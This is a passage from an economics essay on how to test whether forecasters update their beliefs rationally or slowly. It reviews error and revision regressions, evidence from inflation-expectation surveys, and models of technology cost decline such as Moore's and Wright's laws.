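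*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites later estimates from one model in which productivity growth fell back to a low rate in 2005. If so, the economists who had raised their long-run estimates to over 2% by 2004 did so just before the faster growth ended. In the paper's own model, there was no lasting acceleration. Growth most likely halved once, in the early 1970s, and households and firms took this into account only in the 2000s. But the Council of Economic Advisers had already cut its published estimate from 2.8% to 1.5% between 1970 and 1979, so estimates of how long people took to learn depend on whose beliefs researchers measure and how they measure them.

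### Making the defence refutable

If forecasters may start with any beliefs at all, almost any record is consistent with rational learning. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a standard theorem to this effect: if someone's choices after each piece of news match the plans she would have made for it in advance, economists can always describe her as a Bayesian, though perhaps one who misunderstands the news. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) similarly shows that when researchers see only people's choices, Bayesian updating could have produced any beliefs that explain those choices. Eusepi and Preston report that critics of learning models also complain of too many degrees of freedom, and they recommend using surveys of expectations to narrow the options.

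Farmer and colleagues are open to this criticism, because they searched for the initial beliefs that best reproduced the errors and only afterwards argued that those beliefs were reasonable. But for interest rates they adjusted only four numbers to match more than two dozen statistics, though many of these are closely related. The fit is looser for the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth, where they adjusted six numbers. The simulated forecasts for two years ahead were too high by 1.65 percentage points on average, while the real ones were too high by only 0.27. The productivity study is a stronger test in this respect, because its main gain came from data that predate most of the episode.

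A low starting probability also explains a shorter delay than it may seem to. In the break example, a forecaster who began with a one-in-a-million chance of a break would still reach 50% after about seven years. To explain 15 years of disbelief, she would have to begin at about one in ten trillion. She could instead claim that the series is very noisy, but other people can check that claim against its past data.

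The defence that slow forecasters were rational but unlucky can be refuted if they state their probability of a break and their estimate of the noise before the outcomes arrive. If they give each of 40 technologies, chosen in advance, a 5% chance of speeding up, they should expect about two to do so. If the technologies are independent, the probability that ten or more speed up is about 1 in 50,000, so bad luck would no longer be a good explanation if ten did. A common cause such as cheaper computing would weaken this test, since many technologies could then speed up together.

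An average error near zero would not by itself confirm the defence, because forecasters can achieve it with a simple rule. In *Adaptive agents may be smarter than you think*, Palestrini, Delli Gatti and colleagues (2024) simulated an economy whose firms forecast prices with the adaptive rule and made sizeable errors on average. When the firms added the average of the last four price changes to their forecasts, the average error fell almost to zero, even in a growing economy, although they had not worked out what the best forecast would be. A better test is whether forecasters change their gain when the evidence changes. By Muth's formula, someone who moves by 10% of each surprise in a noisy series should move by much more in a less noisy one with equally large lasting changes.

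Probability forecasts allow another test. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) compares how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty it removes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, p, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p). For Bayesians whose starting probabilities are right on average, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever process generates the data. If people update too slowly, movement is on average smaller than the fall in uncertainty by the time the outcome is known. The test needs many separate questions because the equality holds only on average. In the eight quarters of the break example, movement was 0.18 while uncertainty rose by 0.14, so even a perfect Bayesian would have seemed to change her mind too much.

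## What forecast errors and revisions can show

Researchers can test numerical forecasts against Muth's condition that nothing the forecaster knew at the time should help to predict her error. Probabilities and arrival dates need somewhat different tests. Slow updating affects the results of most of the tests, but private information, deliberate caution or a single unlucky break can have similar effects.

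### The average error

The simplest test is to average the errors over many forecasts. A rational forecaster's average should be close to zero. If growth keeps rising, a slow forecaster's forecasts stay too low, and the average shows this. After a single slope break, though, her errors add up to a fixed total, so their average over a long record can also be close to zero. In the doubling example, with a break of 0.32 doublings a quarter and a gain of 0.25, her one-quarter forecasts are too low by an average of 0.14 doublings over the first two years, but by only 0.03 over ten years.

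Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, examined US business forecasts for 1953 to 1963 and found that the main bias was to underestimate output and consumption. One set of forecasts for annual consumption averaged $287.6 billion, while the first official figures averaged $296.4 billion. This bias accounted for 76% of the set's mean squared error.

The choice of scale can make an unbiased forecast look biased. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty, measured in doublings, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one doubling. Her median forecast has no bias on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale the average outcome is 27% above her forecast.

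A forecaster can also aim low on purpose. Suppose she is penalized three times as heavily, per doubling of error, for forecasting too high as for forecasting too low. Her best forecast is then the number that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. If her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.32 doublings, this number is 0.22 doublings below her best estimate, and her average error stays at 0.22 doublings however quickly she updates.

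Economists call this asymmetric loss. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, prove that it biases one-period forecasts without making their errors correlated, as long as the spread and shape of the forecaster's uncertainty stay constant. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* shows that when uncertainty varies, the best amount of bias varies too. If the forecaster's uncertainty doubled for two years, she would aim 0.43 too low, and large positive errors would cluster in those years. To handle such cases generally, Patton and Timmermann test the marginal loss from each error instead of the error itself. For this forecaster, that means checking whether outcomes exceed her forecasts 75% of the time in both calm and uncertain periods.

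### Errors that repeat

To find out whether errors repeat, researchers regress each error on an earlier one. For forecasts one period ahead, the regression is

e(t) = intercept + slope × e(t−1) + remainder

and both the intercept and the slope should be zero under rational updating. In Muth's series with q = 0.1, the correlation between successive errors depends on the gain as follows. The last column gives the number of errors at which a correlation of this size is two standard errors from zero:

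| Gain | Correlation of successive errors | Errors needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 56 |
| 0.27 (best) | 0 | – |
| 0.50 | −0.18 | 121 |

Even rational forecasts have correlated errors when they look more than one period ahead. Suppose a forecaster publishes a one-year forecast every quarter. Her error is the sum of four quarters of news that she could not foresee, and her next error includes three of the same four quarters. If each quarter brings equally large news, forecasts made one quarter apart have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.5 at two quarters, 0.25 at three and zero at four. In general, the errors of rational forecasts h periods ahead are correlated up to h − 1 periods apart. Hakkio (1980), in *Expectations and the Forward Exchange Rate*, describes the same problem in weekly data on four-week exchange rate forecasts,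 where errors up to three weeks apart overlap.

Twelve consecutive quarterly forecasts, each looking one year ahead and each too low, contain only three errors that do not overlap, so they are weaker evidence of lag than they may appear. Overlapping errors are correlated, and late data can add to the correlation. A fair test, such as the one in Eva and Winkler (2023), *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, predicts each error from the latest error that forecasters could have known when they made the forecast.

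Businesses that forecast demand for many products need an automatic warning when errors start to repeat. D. W. Trigg's tracking signal, from 1964, divides a smoothed average of the errors by a smoothed average of their absolute sizes:

S(t) = s × e(t) + (1 − s) × S(t−1)

A(t) = s × |e(t)| + (1 − s) × A(t−1)

signal = S(t)/A(t)

The signal stays near zero when positive and negative errors balance and reaches 1 when every error is positive. Baylor University's *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts* gives a warning level of 0.5 for s = 0.1 and 0.74 for s = 0.2.

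The signal can miss a slow forecaster because she partly corrects her errors. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, simulated 1,000 series that each jumped once to a new level, and forecast them with the adaptive rule. He compared a signal like Trigg's with a running total of all past errors, also divided by their average absolute size, and set both to give a false alarm about once in 100 periods. With s = 0.1, a forecasting gain of 0.3 and a jump of one standard deviation, the smoothed signal took 41 periods on average to give a warning, and the running total took 8. The errors shrank as the forecast moved towards the new level, so the smoothed signal often fell back before it reached its warning level, while the running total kept the early errors.

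A slope break is a jump in the growth rate, so a running total of errors in growth forecasts is the better alarm for it. But an alarm shows only that errors have accumulated, which can also happen when a rational forecaster is still unsure about a real break.

### Forecasts against outcomes

Mincer and Zarnowitz also proposed a regression of outcomes on forecasts:

outcome = intercept + slope × forecast + remainder

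Rational forecasts give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. (Muth's point that rational forecasts understate changes concerns the reverse regression, of forecasts on outcomes.) If the slope is below 1, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, so the forecasts vary too much. A slope above 1 means that they vary too little, as they do when an average forecast absorbs only part of each piece of news. The mean squared error then has three parts:

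(average error)² + (1 − slope)² × variance of forecasts + variance of remainder

If the regression stayed the same, a forecaster could use it to correct her forecasts and remove the first two parts. In the 1953–63 data, all the slopes were below 1, though most were above 0.9. So the forecasts that underestimated consumption on average did not vary too little.

This regression can mislead when a trend has just changed pace. Suppose growth is constant for eight quarters, then rises once and stays at its new level for eight more. A forecaster corrects her estimate of growth with a gain of 0.25. Over all 16 quarters the slope is about 1.2, which correctly suggests that she reacted too little. Over the last eight quarters the slope is zero, because outcomes were constant while her forecasts rose. A researcher who saw only those eight quarters might conclude that she had over-reacted.

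### Successive revisions of one forecast

William Nordhaus's test needs several forecasts of the same event, such as inflation in a given year. Write R(t) for the latest revision:

R(t) = intercept + slope × R(t−1) + remainder

A rational forecaster's successive forecasts of one event form a martingale, as her probabilities do, so her revisions are uncorrelated. Someone who updates slowly spreads her response to one piece of news over several revisions, so her revisions are positively correlated. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests.

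The test doesn't require the outcome, so researchers can apply it to forecasts for 2035 long before then. Eva and Winkler suggest that revisions are also easier to predict than errors because revisions contain less noise. But the number of events is often small. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts* uses UK inflation forecasts that respondents revised monthly for two years, typically with 23 forecasts for each event but only seven events. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) recommends pooling revisions across events to make the test more powerful.

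Deliberate caution can also make revisions predictable. The forecaster who aims for a 25% chance of a lower outcome subtracts more for more distant dates because she is less certain about them. If each quarter's growth has independent noise of 0.32 doublings, she subtracts 0.43 doublings a year ahead and 0.22 a quarter ahead. Her forecast therefore rises by 0.21 on average between those two points, even without good news. This rise increases the average revision. If the rise is steady, it affects the intercept, whereas slow updating raises the slope.

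### Average errors and average revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, found a way to estimate how slowly a group updates. Let F(t) now be the group's average forecast, made at time t, for a fixed later date. Let E(t) be the best possible forecast with all the information available at t. Suppose that each period a random share λ of the group does not update, and everyone else adopts E(t). Those who do not update still hold last period's average forecast, on average, so

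F(t) = (1 − λ) × E(t) + λ × F(t−1)

Solving for E(t) gives

E(t) = F(t) + λ/(1 − λ) × [F(t) − F(t−1)]

The outcome is E(t) plus news that nobody could foresee at t. Subtracting F(t) from both therefore gives

outcome − F(t) = λ/(1 − λ) × [F(t) − F(t−1)] + later news

The left side is the average error, and the bracket is the average revision. A regression of errors on revisions should therefore have an intercept of zero and a slope of λ/(1 − λ). Under the same assumptions, the slope in Nordhaus's test is λ.

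In another model, everyone updates every period, but each person sees the truth with her own noise and moves her forecast a fraction G (the gain) of the way toward what she sees. The noise cancels in the average, and the slope of average forecast errors on average revisions is (1 − G)/G. A slope of 1 means either that half the group did not update (λ = 0.5) or that everyone has a gain of 0.5. A slope of 3 corresponds to λ = 0.75 or G = 0.25. Information rigidity is λ in the model where some people do not update and 1 − G in the model with noise. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a positive slope for US inflation forecasts.

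A group's average forecast can under-react even if every member is rational. Suppose a quantity will change by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each person sees the change plus her own independent noise, which is also +1 or −1 with equal probability. If she sees 2, she knows the change is +1. If she sees 0, either change is equally likely, so she forecasts no change. When the change is +1, about half the group sees 2 and half sees 0, so the average forecast is only about +0.5.

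| True change | What she sees | Her revision | Her error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Across the four cases, individual revisions and errors are uncorrelated, so no forecaster could improve her forecast by reacting more. But when the true change is +1, the average revision and the average error are both 0.5, and when it is −1, both are −0.5. Regressing the average error on the average revision therefore gives a slope of 1. Anyone who saw all the forecasts would know the true change, but each forecaster sees only part of the evidence.

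To judge whether individuals update rationally, researchers regress each person's forecast errors on that person's own revisions. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) did this in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* and found that individual forecasters typically over-reacted to news while the average forecast under-reacted. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry report in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* that expectations respond too little at first to the main shocks behind the business cycle, then overshoot later.

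The formula with G needs adjusting when everyone reads the same noisy figure, as often happens with a published technology index. Shared noise does not cancel when forecasts are averaged, so an ordinary regression no longer recovers G. In Muth's series with q = 0.1 and the best gain, the slope is 2.7 if the noise is private but zero if it is shared, because nobody can then improve on the forecast.

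After a break in a trend's slope, the ratio of remaining error to revision also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. The forecaster in the first section removed half of her one-year error within six months without changing her estimate of growth. Her revision and her remaining error were both 0.64 doublings, so the ratio was 1, which the formula converts to a gain of 0.5. Her two-year forecast also rose by 0.64, but its remaining error was 1.93, so the ratio was 3. For trending series, the slopes relating errors to revisions are therefore comparable only at the same forecast distance, and they do not directly measure how fast people learn about growth.

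### Reluctance to revise

Professional forecasters sell a consistent story as well as a number, and clients may distrust someone whose view changes every month. Coibion and Gorodnichenko model a forecaster who knows E(t) but chooses F(t) to minimise

expected squared error + k × [F(t) − F(t−1)]²

where k is the weight she gives to consistency. Her best choice satisfies E(t) − F(t) = k × [F(t) − F(t−1)], so her errors and revisions follow the same regression as before, with a slope of k. Someone who knows the truth but hates changing her forecast therefore looks exactly like someone who learns slowly. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, a study of about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982, interprets slow adjustment partly in this way.

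Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing people with different incentives. Academics publish their forecasts, while companies use theirs mainly for their own decisions, so Coibion and Gorodnichenko expected concern for reputation to affect academics more. But academics had the smallest slope in a long-running survey. Results for anonymous consumers and market prices were also broadly similar to those for professionals, which suggests that reputation is not the main cause. Incentives can also push forecasters apart. Eva and Winkler found that individual forecasts scatter too widely around the average, and mention strategic interaction as a possible reason.

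### Information from outside the series

An adaptive forecaster who happens to use the best gain for Muth's series can pass all of these tests, but information from outside the series may still predict her errors. The orthogonality test checks this by regressing errors on a public figure z that was available when she made the forecast:

error = intercept + slope × z(t) + remainder

Under rational updating with full information, the intercept and slope are both zero. For a technology, z might be investment that raises output a year later. A purely adaptive forecaster ignores the investment until output rises, so her forecasts are too low whenever investment has just risen. This test separates purely adaptive from rational updating more sharply than any other.

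Even a very informative figure can be hard to detect in this way. If z revealed each lasting change in Muth's series one period early, with q = 0.1, it would explain only about 7% of the variance of the adaptive forecaster's errors. The choice of z also matters, because testing 20 irrelevant and independent candidates gives a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko reduce this problem by testing a prediction of their models. Public information may predict the average forecast error because some people have not yet absorbed it, but it should stop predicting the error once the regression includes the average forecast revision. In their tests on inflation forecasts, this held for three of four variables, but unemployment still predicted errors. This suggests that people ignore unemployment or misunderstand its effects, though one exception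 among four could also be chance.

### Prediction without hindsight

A regression on the full record uses errors that forecasters could not yet have seen when they made their forecasts. Eva and Winkler therefore require that correcting for a bias improve forecasts in real time. Starting after 40 quarters of data, they re-estimate the regression at each date from only the data available by then and use it to correct the new forecast. They then compare the squared errors of the corrected and original forecasts.

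Using average revisions to correct three-quarter-ahead forecasts would have cut squared errors by about 20% for the US federal funds rate and 5% for housing starts. But it would have raised them by 12% for real GDP growth and 25% for unemployment. Much of the increase in GDP errors came after the start of the pandemic in 2020. Forecasters cut their growth forecasts, and the correction lowered them further because past revisions had usually been too small. The economy then recovered faster than even the original forecasts implied.

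As Eva and Winkler acknowledge, this test detects a stable bias less reliably than a regression on the full record does. It is also unlikely to detect slow learning after a single acceleration, because researchers have to estimate the size of the bias from the same few errors that the forecaster is learning from.

Even when correcting for past errors improves forecasts, the improvement does not establish what caused the errors. Correcting forecasts of ten-year Treasury yields by their past average error would have cut squared errors by 29%, since forecasters kept underestimating the long fall in interest rates. Eva and Winkler note that firm initial beliefs, as in the work of Farmer and colleagues, could explain this repeated underestimation. A forecaster could have noticed the bias from her own record, but with each new forecast she still had to decide whether the fall would continue.

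The table shows what each cause tends to produce over a long record. The column for optimal learning describes the average over all the histories that the forecaster considered possible. After a real acceleration, her results can look for a while like those of a forecaster who uses a fixed low gain.

| Test | Fixed low gain | Optimal learning | Over-reaction | Caution: aims low | Caution: avoids revising |
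| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error | Positive while growth keeps rising | Zero | Near zero | Positive | Positive while growth keeps rising |
| Correlation of non-overlapping errors | Positive | Zero | Negative | Zero if uncertainty is constant | Positive |
| Tracking signal | High after a break | Near zero | Near zero | High | High after a break |
| Outcomes on forecasts, slope | Above 1 | 1 | Below 1 | 1, with an intercept above zero | Above 1 |
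| Correlation of revisions | Positive | Zero | Negative | Near zero, with an upward drift | Positive |
| Average errors on average revisions, slope | Positive | Zero, or positive with private information | Negative, or positive with private information | Near zero | Positive |
| Own errors on own revisions, slope | Positive | Zero | Negative | Near zero | Positive |
| Other public information | Predicts errors | Does not predict errors | Predicts errors with the opposite sign | Does not predict errors if uncertainty is constant | Predicts errors until the regression includes revisions |

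## Inflation expectations

Economists have studied inflation forecasts more than any others, because the records are long and the outcomes are clear. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968. Every quarter, about 40 experts forecast inflation for the current quarter and each of the next four, so researchers can compare successive forecasts for the same quarter. The Livingston Survey of economists began in 1946. The University of Michigan has polled households every month since 1978, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York started a similar survey in 2013.

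Most studies measure inflation with either the consumer price index (CPI), which covers what households buy, or the GDP price index, which covers everything the economy produces. The professionals have forecast the CPI since 1981 and the GDP price index since 1968.

### Errors on the way up and on the way down

US inflation climbed in the 1970s, fell steeply in the early 1980s and surged again in 2021. Forecasters who lag should predict too little inflation during the climbs and too much during the fall. Professional forecasts broadly fit this pattern, and were mostly too low in the 1970s and mostly too high in the early 1980s.

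In the latest episode, households also underestimated inflation at first and then overestimated it. In June 2021, the median household in the Michigan survey expected prices to rise by 4.2% over the next year, but they rose by 9.1%. In June 2022, it expected 5.3%, but prices rose by 3.0%. Eva and Winkler found that professional forecasters also reacted too little to the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022.

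Some households expect very high inflation, which pulls the average forecast above the median. The Michigan average stayed above actual inflation for two decades from about 1990, but after 2020 inflation rose much faster than the average did. In the New York survey, the average was close to actual inflation in 2022, while the median was too low. But the average had always been higher than the median, so its accuracy in 2022 doesn't show that households predicted the surge.

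Over a long record, such errors can cancel out. Liao (2025), in *Adaptive expectations and reaction to information*, examined the professionals' average year-ahead forecasts up to 2024. The mean error was −0.01 percentage points for the CPI and 0.07 for the GDP price index. But the median errors were −0.19 and −0.25, and the largest positive errors exceeded 5 points. Most forecasts were therefore slightly too high, and a few were far too low. Slow updating could produce this pattern, but so could rational forecasts if upward surprises are rare but large.

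### How quickly forecasts absorb news

Coibion and Gorodnichenko regressed average errors on average revisions in professional forecasts of the GDP price index from 1969 to 2010. The slope was 1.23, so when the average forecast had risen by 1 point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by 1.23 points. If forecasters update only occasionally, this slope implies that 55% of them don't update in a given quarter and that the average forecaster updates every six to seven months. If they all update every quarter from noisy information, it implies a gain, or weight on new information, of about 0.45. In both cases, the average forecast reflects about 90% of a piece of news after four quarters.

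The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.50 that is consistent with a delay of about four to ten months. Other surveys and methods give a similar range. *Information Rigidity* cites estimates of four months for the European Central Bank's survey of professionals and about ten months for the Livingston Survey. When Coibion and Gorodnichenko pooled forecasts of several economic variables in 12 countries, the slope ranged from 0.3 in Canada to almost 1 in Spain.

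Forecasters seem to pay more attention when inflation is high and the economy is unstable. Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated that the slope for US forecasts fell through the 1970s, reached its lowest point in 1983–84 and then rose during the calmer decades that followed. It also fell during recessions. One to two years after a recession began, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that forecasters absorbed all news at once.

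The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed forecasts faster. In August, forecasters expected the US economy to grow by about 2% over the year to the first quarter of 2002. In October they expected it to shrink by 0.5%, and by February they had raised their forecasts substantially. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found no sign of slow updating in the quarters after the attacks and some sign of overshooting.

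These changes are evidence against a fixed gain. Muth's formula implies that a rational forecaster should raise her gain when lasting changes become larger relative to noise, and the professionals seem to have done something similar. It is less clear that inflation itself drew their attention, since the whole economy was volatile in the 1970s. Inflation targets should make inflation steadier and less worth watching, yet the slope rose by only about 0.1 in countries that adopted them, and the increase was not statistically significant.

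If attention fades in calm periods, forecasters will be least attentive when an inflation surge begins. This may help explain why they responded slowly in 2021, after decades of mostly low inflation.

### Over-reaction by individuals

Bordalo and colleagues found that individual forecasters tend to revise too much, even though the average forecast moves too little. For inflation, the evidence that individuals over-revise is weaker than the evidence that the average moves too little. In Liao's data, the slopes for individuals range from −0.14 to −0.02, and none is statistically significant. Kucinskas and Peters (2019), in *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, instead traced how forecast errors develop after a shock and found that individuals also under-react.

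Part of the apparent over-reaction comes from random noise in individual forecasts. Suppose a forecaster still believes, as she did last quarter, that inflation will be 3%, but writes 3.5% by mistake. Her revision is 0.5 points too high and her error is 0.5 points lower than it would have been, even though she hasn't reacted to any news. Such noise makes the slope for individuals more negative but cancels in the average forecast.

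Forecasters may also be influenced by each other's forecasts. Baley and Turen (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, show that professionals revise their inflation forecasts rarely but by large amounts, especially when those forecasts are far from the consensus. In the paper's model, this behaviour can look like over-reaction.

Eva and Winkler found a more reliable pattern in individual forecasts, where people who forecast above the average last time tend to forecast too high this time. Correcting for this in real time would have cut individuals' squared errors by 3% for the CPI and 14% for the GDP price index, and it helped for every other variable they tested. It would have cut households' squared errors by about 80% or more. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar likewise conclude in *The Formation of Expectations, Inflation, and the Phillips Curve* that departures from fully informed rational expectations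 are especially common among households.

### One rule for several patterns

Average forecasts of inflation are slow to rise and then slow to fall. Angeletos and colleagues estimated how inflation and forecasts respond to the type of shock that causes most of inflation's swings over the business cycle. Forecasts rise less than inflation at first, but after a few quarters they are too high. Angeletos and colleagues explain the slow rise by each person's limited information, and the later excess by people's tendency to overestimate how long changes in inflation last.

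Liao shows that the adaptive rule can produce both phases. Suppose a shock adds 4 points to inflation, and 70% of the remaining effect survives each quarter. A forecaster with a gain of 0.5 would make these errors:

| Quarters after the shock | Effect on inflation, points | Effect on her forecast | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
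| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 |

An adaptive forecaster takes time to notice both a rise in inflation and its fading. Her forecast is too low at first and too high later whenever her gain, the fraction of her last error by which she revises her forecast, is smaller than the share of the shock that survives each quarter.

In Liao's model, every forecaster applies this rule to her own noisy reading of inflation. The average forecast then under-reacts at first and overshoots later, while the noise makes individuals seem to over-react. When a share ρ of any departure from normal inflation survives each quarter, regressing average errors on average revisions h quarters ahead gives

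slope = ρʰ × (1/g − 1/2) − 1/2

This formula can be used to test adaptive updating against rational updating from noisy information (Kalman-filter updating). When changes in inflation last longer, the latest figure is a better guide to future inflation, so a rational forecaster raises her gain and her slope falls. An adaptive forecaster keeps the same gain, so she misses more of the lasting change and her slope rises. The table compares the two for forecasts three quarters ahead. The adaptive forecasters have a gain of 0.5, and the rational forecasters' private noise has the same variance as the shocks to inflation.

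| Share surviving each quarter, ρ | Slope with adaptive updating | Slope with rational updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Liao estimated ρ and the slope in overlapping 20-year windows and found that they rose and fell together, as adaptive updating predicts. But two slowly drifting series can appear related by chance. When Liao compared their changes from one window to the next, the relation was statistically significant only for the GDP price index. That index has 139 windows, but its record is only long enough for two full windows that don't overlap.

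The estimated effect is also larger than the theory predicts. With the gain that matches the average slope for the GDP price index, the formula implies that a 0.01 rise in ρ raises the slope by about 0.05. Liao's estimates for that index are 0.22 to 0.24, or about 0.11 when comparing changes, so something besides ρ must have been moving the slope.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko had earlier compared forecasts across variables and countries, and their result favours rational updating. Forecasters absorbed news faster for variables whose changes last longer, and more slowly for noisier ones. Persistence and noise together accounted for 20–30% of the differences in slope. Neither test settles the question, because both rely on rough estimates of ρ and the slope.

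The adaptive rule also fits the forecasts only loosely. Liao's slopes are 0.72 for the CPI and 1.07 for the GDP price index, which imply gains of 0.47 to 0.68, depending on the index and period. But when Liao directly measured how far the average forecast moved after each surprise, the gains were only 0.15 to 0.24. If forecasters followed the rule, both methods should give about the same gain.

### Whether the patterns last

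A single slope estimated over 40 years can hide large changes in how people forecast. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) looked for such changes in the records of 24 professional forecasters between 1969 and 2014, in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis). They regressed each forecaster's errors in predicting the GDP price index on their own forecast revisions. Over the whole period, 14 of the 24 looked fully rational, with an intercept and slope that could both be zero. Five seemed to over-react, two seemed to under-react, and three had a non-zero intercept.

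Frydman and Stillwagon then tested whether the intercept or slope had changed over time. At least one of them had changed for every forecaster. The intercept changed for 23 people and the slope for 15. The timing and direction of the changes varied widely among forecasters. A forecaster who looks rational over 40 years may therefore have had long runs of errors in both directions.

They conclude that neither rational expectations nor the main behavioural theories describe these forecasters, because both usually assume that people's methods, or changes in those methods, follow a fixed pattern. In their view, forecasters know the economy can change in ways nobody can foresee, and they change their methods accordingly.

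The number of changes depends on the test. A more common method, which requires the intercept and slope to change together, found changes for only 13 of the 24. Even so, the result is a serious problem for a fixed adaptive rule, though less so for learning in general, since people who adjust their gain as conditions change would also produce unstable slopes.

To see whether forecasters could have used these patterns at the time, Eva and Winkler applied their real-time test to the professionals' average forecasts three quarters ahead. The table shows how much each correction reduced the squared errors. A negative number means the correction made the forecasts worse.

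| Correction based on | GDP price index | CPI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest average revision | −2% | 1.5% |
| Average past error | −42% | −7% |
| Latest known error | 12% | −4% |
| Level of the forecast | −48% | −4% |

Most of the corrections would have made the forecasts less accurate. Eva and Winkler think isolated successes, such as the 12%, are probably due to chance, given how many tests they ran. The small gain from using revisions to correct CPI forecasts came mostly in 2021 and 2022, and the same correction would have made forecasts worse between 2007 and 2020. Even with hindsight, revisions helped explain errors in forecasts of the GDP price index mainly around 1975 and after the 2020 recession.

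Forecasters' own revisions were easier to predict. Using the previous revision to predict the next one would have cut squared errors by about 7% for both measures, which is some evidence that forecasters updated slowly and that people could have noticed this at the time.

These results weaken the case for a constant bias in inflation forecasts, but they don't rule out a lag when inflation changes sharply. A correction for slow updating can help only when there is new information to respond to, and in years with little news it mostly adds noise. Sharp rises in inflation are rare, so a forecaster who learned from the 1970s to revise more would have had to wait until 2021 for a comparable test.

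### What carries over to technology

Inflation forecasts offer one benchmark for how quickly people update their estimates of a technology's growth rate. If people updated these estimates as quickly as professionals absorb inflation news, with a gain of 0.45 a quarter, they would build about 90% of a slope break into their forecasts within a year. Taking several years would be slow by comparison, although a noisier series would justify a lower gain.

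Attention probably affects technology forecasts too. Professional forecasters absorbed news about inflation fastest after a shock that everyone could see. A change in a technology's rate of progress is harder to notice at first, so forecasters would probably absorb it more slowly.

Overshooting is less likely in technology forecasts than in inflation forecasts. Inflation tends to return to its usual level, and central banks raise interest rates to bring it back. During a surge, a forecaster who expects inflation to fall again may be relying on a well-tested theory of what the central bank will do. No institution tries to return the growth of computing power to a target. If a technology's growth rate rises and stays high, an adaptive forecaster's estimates will rise toward the new rate without overshooting it, while a forecaster who expects a return to the old rate will keep predicting too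 little growth.

Forecast errors can also be much larger for technology than for inflation. When professionals underestimated a year's inflation by more than 5 points, their forecast of the price level was about 5% too low. In the doubling example, the first one-year forecast after the break was too low by a factor of 2.4. The professionals' quarterly forecasts extend only about a year ahead, so their record provides little evidence about forecasts of the next decade.

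## Forecasts of technology costs

Records of technology costs cover dozens of products, often over several decades, and forecasters can be judged against a simple rule that extends the past rate of improvement. Because costs fall as a technology improves, a forecaster who lags behind the trend predicts costs that are too high, which is a negative error. The same lag leads her to predict too little installation of the technology, which is a positive error.

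### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage every year. With y for the natural logarithm of the cost,

y(t) = y(0) + μ × t

where μ is negative if the technology is improving. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated that transistors became about 39% cheaper every year and solar modules about 10% cheaper. (This is J. Doyne Farmer, not the Farmer of the interest rate study.)

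Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft production. Each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything made so far, lowers the cost by a constant percentage. With x for the logarithm of cumulative production,

y = y(0) + ω × x

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate an experience exponent (ω) of −0.38 for solar modules, which means their cost falls by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

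If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, the two laws give the same forecast, because μ then equals ω × r. Lafond and colleagues compared them on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the actual future production, which no real forecaster would have, yet its errors were only slightly smaller than the other law's. Summing production over the years smooths out its fluctuations. When production grows by about 10% a year, the growth of cumulative production varies only about 22% as much as the growth of annual production, so cumulative production is hard to distinguish from a steady exponential.

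Moore's law and Wright's law will give different cost forecasts once production growth slows, as it eventually must for solar power. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law and $12–15 under Wright's law.

### How large the errors should be

Farmer and Lafond turned Moore's law into a model that also predicts its own errors. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady drift plus a random shock:

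y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

The shocks are permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost instead of returning to an old trend line. She estimates μ as the average change over the last m years and extends it. If the shocks have variance K², her error h years ahead has variance

K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from her error in estimating the drift, which has variance K²/m and affects every year of the forecast.

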